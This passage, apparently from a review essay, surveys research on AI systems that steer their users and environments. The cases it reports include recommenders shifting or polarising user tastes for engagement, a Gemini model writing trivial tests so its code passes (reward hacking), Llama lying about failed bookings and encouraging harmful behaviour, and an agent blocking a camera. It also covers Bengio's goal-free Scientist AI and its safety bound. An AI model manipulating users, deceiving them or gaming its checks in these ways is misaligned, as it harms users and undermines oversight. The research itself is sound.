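| The same, with an outer learner that maximises total reward over each interval | Cooperates only if the interval is longer than one round | Mostly defects |
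| Q-learning on the current reward | Mostly cooperates in 10 of 30 runs | Never mostly cooperates |

Population-based training favoured cooperation even when it compared the learners after every round, on that round's reward alone. An agent's reward depends on what it did in the previous round, so selecting on current reward also selects for past behaviour. Suppose five agents are cooperating and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, and the procedure replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. In the next round the copy also earns 0.5, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5. A round later both defectors earn −0.5 while the cooperators earn 0, so the procedure starts to replace defectors with cooperators.

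Q-learning can go wrong for a similar reason without any population. It estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that followed it. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous move cooperates mainly after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects mainly after defecting, which earns −0.5, so cooperating can look better. Krueger and colleagues found this failure only when they started the agent in the cooperative state and gave it an artificial memory of a bad defection. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

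Within each test, the available actions, their effects and the rewards were the same under every method, so the learners were equally able to change their own data. Whether they did so depended on how training selected among the learners.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the benefit then goes to the next learner in that copy, which may be a rival in the same population. Context swapping brought steering close to its level under ordinary training in both tests, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

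### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each reader would click, and its prediction determined which article appeared at the top. Seeing an article at the top made that type of reader more interested in its topic. Readers also became more loyal to the service, in proportion to their interest in the top article. They compared ordinary training with a version that trained 20 networks and, every ten steps, copied the most accurate over the least accurate. They ran each version 20 times.

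Recommenders trained with copying became accurate sooner. They also changed the mix of readers faster, and changed readers' interests both faster and more. Better prediction could explain some of this, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those trained with copying caused more change than the others above 60% accuracy but less below it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

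Ordinary training changed the readership too, because the simulation made every recommendation influential. The experiment therefore tested whether selection increased a shift that would have happened anyway. The pattern depended on the settings. It held when the reader types started out about equally common and the mix of readers could change faster than their interests.

Context swapping did not help here. All the copies started with the same readers, but the readers became different over time, so swapping could move a recommender to readers for whom its predictions no longer worked. Swapping mainly slowed learning under ordinary training, and it did not noticeably reduce the shift when the researchers combined it with copying.

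### Recommenders that plan for engagement

Unlike population-based training, which reveals long-run incentives by accident, reinforcement learning is usually designed to pursue long-run reward. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained one simulated recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a series of recommendations. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage, and users' tastes could change over time.

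They scored the recommended items by users' tastes at the time, by users' initial tastes, and by the tastes users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

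The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The items users then chose were worth almost nothing by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. A long-term recommender with a different objective (last row) stayed closest to users' original tastes, so planning ahead does not have to produce such shifts.

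Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a simulation in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. Their results show that this can happen but don't measure how often it happens on real platforms.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes such a strategy one recommendation at a time. The researchers trained a recommender with Q-learning, this time on long-term clicks. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Showing partisan users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side.

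With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and spent the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one, so showing eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 expected clicks. If those eight articles raised the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article to the simulation's maximum of 75%, the next 15 left-wing articles would get 5.25 more expected clicks.

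Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* if a recommender could increase its expected reward by changing users' opinions. A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend had its recommendations not affected opinions. One could test this directly by training the same algorithm on users whose opinions never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead infer exploitation from the three phases and from the recommender's treatment of centrists, whom it could not polarise and mostly showed centrist articles.

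The tampering may have added little reward, since a simple rule that recommended sources at random for ten rounds and then kept recommending the most-clicked one earned similar rewards. Even so, repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy.

### Changing only the planning horizon

*MONA* compares long-term and short-sighted training more closely, although its experiments involve influence over tests and cameras rather than people. In one task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another for code that passed them.

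Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its measured score rose while its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. *MONA* used the same rewards but let each one reinforce only the step that earned it. The model trained this way had a lower measured score but wrote better code. Both models tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

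In a second task, an agent on a grid had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box to collect the reward for pushing in two. Agents that optimised one step at a time, guided by an overseer's approval of each move, did not learn to block the camera.

The source of the approval also mattered. In another task, the researchers based approval of the first step on how well a frozen copy of the model completed the second. The exploit returned, even though the training was still short-sighted, because the approval now depended on outcomes. A short horizon removes an incentive only if the consequences do not affect the learner's score in some other way.

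It also does not address influence that is rewarded within a single step. *MONA* gives the example of a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear and immediately gets a good rating.

### Language models trained on people's reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so they involved little long-term planning.

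Before training, the model mostly behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage people who wanted approval for violence or drug use. It also learned to tell customers that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. Its most direct influence on behaviour was on users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as taking up smoking. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

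They also ran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users willing to reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave the others appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Averaging over all users would also hide most of this effect. If the model completely changed the behaviour of 2% of people and did not affect anyone else, performative power over the whole population, measured in total variation, would be only 0.02.

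Mixing in safety data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but led it to talk customers out of booking instead.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a method that looks even less like reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 chose between the messages in each pair, and the researchers trained the model to imitate the winner. The training was ordinary supervised learning with no reward in its formula, but the audience's choices had already determined which messages entered the training data.

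Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0%, and to 4.8% when the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The exception was Llama's share, which fell from 7.8% to 6.6%, and to 5.5% with comment prediction. The main comparison is with each model before training, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of it does.

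El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This shows that training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to people. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6% after training, which is far too little for deception to explain most of the gain.

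The evidence that training leads systems to exploit their influence over people still comes mostly from simulations. In all the recommender and audience-feedback experiments above, software simulated the people during training, and the language models were much smaller than today's best. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others that involved real people and found similar effects in lower-stakes settings. In that study, models trained on evaluators' feedback learned to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding answers.

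### Selection without further training

A language model can also respond to its effects after training has ended. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues, including Meena Jagadeesan, named one form of this *in-context reward hacking*. In their example, an agent asked to increase engagement on Twitter reads its earlier tweets and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. The model's parameters never change. Its outputs change the world, and the text it then reads about the results shapes its next outputs.

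The traffic broadcaster could develop in the same way. If an operator asked a language model for accurate forecasts and showed it a log of past messages and traffic, the model might start sending the warning every day. An auditor who examined only how the model was trained would find no reward for causing traffic jams.

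## Whether a system can steer without a goal

None of the measures of steering capacity takes the system's own goal as an input, so a system without a goal can score highly on any of them. It is harder to tell whether such a system would ever use that capacity.

A system can steer an outcome without having a goal, as repeated retraining shows. Suppose a model publishes the chance that a petrol station will run dry at the weekend, and its operator retrains it every week on what happened. If the forecast is below 50%, drivers buy fuel as usual and 5% of stations run out. If it is 50% or higher, drivers rush to fill up and 99% run out. After a first forecast of 30%, the model therefore publishes 5% from then on, and after a first forecast of 60%, it publishes 99%. Both 5% and 99% are stable points, and if the model could publish either, its performative power over a station's supply is 0.94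 in total variation. In the second case, its first forecast leads it to cause shortages every weekend, although its training never compared shortages with full tanks.

Sometimes a system can't avoid having an influence. As the Alignment Forum discussion *counterfactual control incentives* points out, if every post a recommender can show would change a user's opinion, that opinion will change whichever post it chooses.

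One could object that fitting the data is itself a goal, and that the fuel model pursues it very well. Answering this objection requires a more precise test of whether a system has a goal.

### Would the system adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The mouse reaches the square it heads for 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way, so it gets the cheese 70% of the time by heading right and 30% by heading left. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, a mouse that had learned this would start heading left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size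 to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Some systems pass this test only together with the process that created them. If somebody changed a heater so that it cooled the room, its thermostat would work as before. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

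The fuel model with its weekly retraining also seems to pass. If drivers became more nervous, so that 10% of stations ran out even after a low forecast, retraining would raise the forecast from 5% to 10%. However, the full definition is stricter. A system values a variable for its own sake only if two conditions hold:

- Its behaviour still responds to changes in how that variable works when the variable no longer affects anything else.
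- Its behaviour stops responding when its own outputs no longer affect anything.

The fuel model fails the second condition. Suppose nobody reads the forecasts, and shortages rise from 5% to 10% because of a delivery problem. Retraining would still raise the forecast to 10%, but a system whose goal was to cause or prevent shortages would have no reason to adjust forecasts that nobody reads.

The conclusion changes if we add the training loss to the variables. Retraining would stop adjusting the forecasts if they no longer affected the loss, so the retraining process counts as an agent that pursues a low loss. The objection is right to that extent. But a forecaster can lower its loss either by fitting its forecasts to people's behaviour or by changing that behaviour to fit its forecasts, and only the second is steering for a purpose.

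The biased coin example distinguishes a forecaster that steers for accuracy from one that only retrains. In one case the coins respond to the announced forecast, and in the other they land heads 75% of the time whatever is announced. Retraining settles on 75% in both cases. A forecaster that steers for accuracy announces 75% for the unresponsive coins but 83% for the responsive ones, because it can improve its accuracy by shifting their odds. Retraining adapts to the data without accounting for how its own announcements helped produce them.

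Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and objectives if every agent responds optimally to each change. A retrained predictor doesn't respond optimally, so this comparison goes beyond what they prove.

### Does a goal predict the behaviour?

A second test asks how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. For a utility function $U$ and a policy $\pi$, their measure is

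$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is a decision with $|D|$ options, and $\mathbf{pa}_D$ is what the system observes before making it. Each $\pi'$ models an agent that pursues $U$ with a certain level of success and behaves as randomly as that level allows. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does.

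Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also assigns an 80% probability to going towards the cheese, and the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does one that always goes away from it, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

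MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero on their measure of goal-directedness for any goal it cannot affect. By that measure, a system must have some ability to influence an outcome to be directed at it, but it can have that ability without being directed at the outcome.

The paper doesn't discuss forecasters, but we can apply its measure to the coin. Suppose a forecaster can announce any whole percentage for coins with $X = +1$. One that always announces the stable 75% scores about 0.4 nats out of a possible 4.6 for the goal of getting more heads, because a forecaster with that goal would announce 100%. It scores about 1.1 for the goal of being accurate after publication. A forecaster that always announces the optimal 83% scores the full 4.6 for accuracy after publication.

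The measure separates the two forecasters, but it can also give a high score to a system with no goal. A traffic service that always named road A because its software was stuck would get the highest possible score for the goal of filling road A. The score compares a goal only with random behaviour, so it doesn't rule out other explanations, such as a fixed rule. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that any deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. They suggest that changing the environment and watching whether the behaviour changes, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish real goals from spurious ones.

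The measure can also reveal intermediate goals. If a recommender could affect clicks only by changing opinions, it would score at least as high for some goal about opinions as for any goal about clicks. But real posts also attract clicks directly, so this guarantee usually wouldn't apply. Computing the score requires trying different policies in the system's environment, which is much easier in a grid world than on a platform with millions of users.

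### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most detailed attempt to design a powerful predictor without goals is Scientist AI, a proposal led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for it and a mathematical safety argument, but not a finished system. The predictor would estimate how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed dataset. It would be trained to match the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from a set of initial beliefs and the data. Most texts would enter the dataset as records that somebody said something, so the predictor would learn to explain people's goals and claims instead of imitating them.

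The central requirement is *consequence-invariant training*. Nothing in the training objective, the updates or the choice between saved versions of the model may favour a predictor because of what would happen if somebody deployed its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. For example, training corrects the predictor if it wrongly predicts that a warning will calm drivers, but never rewards it for calming them.

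Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version. Imagine rearranging possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. Let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor $Q$ after this relabelling. Let $T(Q \to Q')$ be the probability that one step of training turns $Q$ into another predictor $Q'$. This probability and the training objective $J$ must satisfy

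$$J(\sigma Q) = J(Q), \qquad T(Q \to Q') = T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q').$$

If training favoured predictors that caused heads, it would treat a predictor differently after the swap, which would break the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the formal and informal requirements to future work.

The paper illustrates the symmetry with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range makes itself correct, so whoever chooses the forecasts can steer the number. Under the paper's assumptions about the prior, a predictor with the symmetry that announces a 60% chance of moving up at +3 must announce 40% at −3, so it can't push the number towards +10 from both positions.

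The predictor could still pull the number towards 0 from both sides, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The same rule would also allow it to push positive numbers towards +10 and negative ones towards −10. If the number were a person's political position, the symmetry would prevent the predictor from moving everyone to the right, but not from moving everyone to the centre or to the nearer extreme. The actual requirement is also weaker than this example suggests, because it applies to the training process, not to every predictor it produces. A half-trained predictor will usually make some lopsided errors.

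Consequence-invariance also applies to one training run at a time, and what happens after deployment can enter the dataset for the next run. The informal requirement is meant to remove the goal, and the fuel model's weekly retraining meets it as long as nobody chooses between models by how they performed after deployment. The retraining can still lock drivers into a shortage every weekend.

### Forecasts that allow for their own publication

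In an earlier version of the proposal, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggested predicting what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no effect on anything. This removes any reason to steer, but the published forecast may be wrong about the real world. For the biased coin, the forecast would be 70% heads, but publishing it would raise the chance of heads to 74%.

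The 2026 version treats publication as an intervention. The predictor answers questions of the form "how likely is $y$ if we publish the forecast $q$?", and each such question has one correct posterior answer. Separate code, called the *scaffold*, then looks for a forecast that agrees with its own effects:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\, do(\tilde Q(y \mid x) = q)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the predictor, $\tilde Q$ is what the scaffold publishes, and $x$ is the context. For the coin, the only solution is 75%, the stable point. The scaffold would reach it without any retraining and would not go on to the more accurate 83%, because a coin that hears 83% lands heads only 77% of the time.

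The scaffold also has a *guardrail*. Before releasing a forecast, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with releasing nothing. If the increase reaches a set threshold, it withholds the forecast.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

A predictor could still be dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event $H$ by more than a chosen limit, compared with never publishing anything. For example, raising a probability from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to its log-odds. They judge the increase by the Bayesian posterior rather than the unknown truth.

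Their theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. Let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

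Within each band, training multiplies the dangerous share by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$, so the share after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability of getting a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed the same bound. If at most one random predictor in a million is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in 1,000.

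The argument therefore depends on whether the two factors are small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that could damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 crucial messages to each. If a random predictor had a 1% chance of making each error, and the errors were independent, its chance of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

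The chance depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If one shared blind spot caused all 10,000 errors, the chance would still be 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lay in directions that barely affect the loss. A neural network reuses the same parameters for every query, so correlated errors seem likely to me, and 1% may be the more relevant figure.

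The argument about $C_{\text{bad}}$ relies on consequence-invariance. Training has no signal that points towards harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only if they happened to share something it does respond to, such as gradient size. This is plausible but unproven, and neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Red-teamers could refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it.

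The argument also works only if the honest posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail. The designers would have to check this separately, because many releases that each add acceptable risk could be unacceptably risky in total.

Bengio and colleagues exclude several other dangers:

- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computation
- deliberate misuse, hostile queries, and data or initial beliefs that somebody has rigged
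- agents built on top of the predictor
- interactions between several such predictors.

The theorem also bounds one kind of harm but doesn't bound influence. A predictor could change what millions of people do without counting as dangerous, provided the change didn't make $H$ much more likely. Its performative power could be as high as that of any other predictor with the same audience and possible outputs.

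### Several forecasts that would all come true

The fuel model can publish either 5% or 99% and be right. The invented traffic service can also be right with more than one forecast, since most drivers take whichever road it predicts most will take. The posterior gives the correct consequences of each announcement but doesn't determine which one to make, so something else must.

Bengio and colleagues assign this choice to the scaffold and require it to follow explicit, audited criteria. Which forecast it publishes depends on those criteria. Both fuel forecasts are self-consistent, so a consistency check can't separate them. If the scaffold chose the forecast with the lower expected squared error, it would publish 99%, which has an error of 0.010 compared with 0.048 for 5%, and cause the shortage. If it chose the forecast with less predicted harm, which Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow,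 it would publish 5%.

A scaffold that chooses a forecast to avoid shortages has a goal in the sense used here, because it selects outputs for their effects. Bengio and colleagues accept this and claim only that any goals should be in code that people can read, not hidden in the predictor's parameters. This helps oversight, but it also means that the safety of the choice depends on the people who write and audit the code.

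Avoiding harm doesn't always determine which forecast to publish either. Suppose that forecasting a win for either of two election candidates would make that candidate win, and the designers consider neither result harmful. Any rule for choosing between the forecasts then decides the election, even a coin toss. The scaffold could publish nothing, as the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues suggests for predictions that would influence elections. But the guardrail will withhold the forecasts only if its designers have listed deciding an election as a harm.

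There may also be no forecast that would come true. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without this care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% is wrong because it triggers the care, and a forecast of 20% is wrong because it prevents the care. Retraining would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold. The most accurate forecast is 70%, which is just low enough that these patients don't get the extra care, and 90% of them die.

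When no self-consistent forecast exists, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. In Hudson's example, that is also 70%, which misses the resulting death rate by 20 points, while any forecast high enough to trigger the care misses by more than 50. The guardrail might not help, because if the hospital gives no extra care without a forecast, publishing 70% doesn't raise anybody's risk compared with publishing nothing. Bengio and colleagues warn that settings where withholding a forecast is risky need separate analysis. In this example, two rules that sound neutral, accuracy and self-consistency, lead to the worst available outcome without anybody or anything aiming at it.

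### How steering can come back

Hudson lists four ways in which a model could end up steering even if nobody trains it on the effects of its predictions:

- The model itself searches for the prediction with the best expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent selects between models, such as population-based training or economic competition.
- The model learns from historical data and then generalises to a setting where it can influence the outcome.
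- Developers build powerful models by some method that doesn't rely on gradients.

The first and third can work together. On historical data, a model that reports what the data imply and a model that looks for the best-scoring answer make the same predictions, because no prediction can change the past. Training on that data alone therefore can't distinguish them. They differ only after deployment, when the model that looks for the best-scoring answer could announce 83% for the coin.

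Bengio and colleagues' partial reply is to train the predictor on questions about the effects of publishing forecasts, including small artificial cases where predictions influence outcomes. Only the posterior has zero loss, so a predictor that distorted its answers to these questions would have a higher loss. But training never reaches zero loss in practice, and they concede that a hidden optimiser could survive in the parameters. They claim that such an optimiser would have to produce a large, coordinated pattern of errors to do serious harm, so the argument again depends on the bound.

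Selection between models is easier to prohibit within one company than across a market. Suppose two firms sell forecasts for separate but identical sets of coins. One announces the stable 75%, while the other has a flawed model that happens to announce 83%. The second firm has a lower average loss, 0.183 compared with 0.188, so customers who compare the firms' records may switch to it. If they do, competition will have selected the forecast that makes coins more predictable, even though neither firm tried to steer. Customers could avoid this by testing both firms on coins that neither firm's forecasts had influenced, which would favour the 75% forecast, but they would need a reason to prefer that test to the firms' actual results.

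A different kind of competition can remove the incentive. Hudson first has the hospital ask for two conditional predictions, the risk with extra care and the risk without it. A single predictor scored on accuracy would then score better by making a false prediction. If it predicted that care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital would withhold care, and the death rate would be 90% instead of 20%. Deaths are easier to predict at the higher rate, so its expected squared error would fall from 0.16 to 0.09.

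Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and pay each one for its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others:

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_{j,a}, q_a).$$

Here $a$ is the action the hospital takes, $q_a$ is the true distribution of outcomes, $p_{i,a}$ is predictor $i$'s forecast, and $s$ is an ordinary accuracy score. Making the patient's fate more predictable now helps every predictor equally, so none gains. Suppose one predictor dishonestly forecasts a 95% risk with care and the other honestly forecasts 20%. If the hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each action, it gives the care, and the dishonest predictor scores 0.56 below the other.

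Hudson proves that with this scoring and a suitable decision rule, the hospital always takes its preferred action in equilibrium. The main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. In a small simulated environment, training on the zero-sum score also removed manipulation that models had already learned. The two firms selling coin forecasts lack this protection, because each firm's forecasts affect only its own customers' coins and make only its own record look better.

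### Other people's goals

An operator can also supply the goal that a predictor lacks. If the predictor accurately predicts the effects of its own forecasts, the operator can use it to learn how the coins would respond to each announcement. A short program could query it about every announcement from 0% to 100% and publish the one predicted to produce the most heads, profit or votes.

This works better the more accurate the predictor is. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent, and their theorem doesn't cover misuse. Their guardrail could block some of these uses, but a malicious operator could remove it. A predictor without goals therefore protects people from aims that arise inside the predictor, but not from the aims of whoever controls it.

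### Where the optimiser ends

Whether an influence serves a goal can depend on how much of the surrounding system we count. This came up in the comments on Nora Ammann's post *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, which argued that predictive systems tend to make people's values simpler and more predictable because firms profit from predictability. Micah Carroll objected that performative power looks only one step ahead (the comment is listed in *All of micahcarroll's Comments + Replies*). Carroll was also lead author of the work that used simulations to train recommenders to plan for engagement.

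Carroll distinguishes accidental side effects from incentivised influence. He says most recommenders select the item a user is most likely to engage with right now. If everyone ends up watching the same things, that is an accident, just as the arrival of television changed how people consumed information although televisions have no goals. Such a recommender may make people less predictable, since clickbait can get a click now but make later behaviour more erratic. Influence is incentivised when a system plans how to change people because the change will help its objective, as recommenders trained on long-term engagement can learn to do.

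He also worries that performative power makes the problem look like corporate greed. He argues that even a well-meaning designer could train a system that manipulates people, because nobody knows how to specify exactly which changes to a person's values are legitimate. This seems a fair criticism of how people often use the measure, but not of its formula, which doesn't include the firm's motives.

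Ammann argues that the same influence can be a side effect of one system and an incentivised effect of a larger one, depending on where the optimiser's boundary is drawn. Today's recommenders may be short-sighted, with much of the pressure towards uniformity coming from the economy around them. A much more powerful AI system might itself plan the influence and carry it out. She was also concerned about a third case, in which firms and markets rely on AI so heavily that the economy as a whole steers people, although no single system in it does.

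We can apply Kenton and colleagues' test to each boundary separately. Suppose a video platform's recommender makes users more extreme. The trained recommender alone is frozen, so it wouldn't adapt if users started to respond differently. The recommender together with its retraining would adapt, but it would also keep adapting if its recommendations had no effect on what users wanted. A wider boundary also includes the managers who test new versions and keep the most profitable. Suppose they keep a version because it makes users more extreme, and extreme users watch more. If extreme users watched less, the managers would keep a different version, and if no version affected users' opinions, they would lose this reason for choosing between them. The firm then aims to change its users' opinions as a means to profit, even though the recommender has no such aim.
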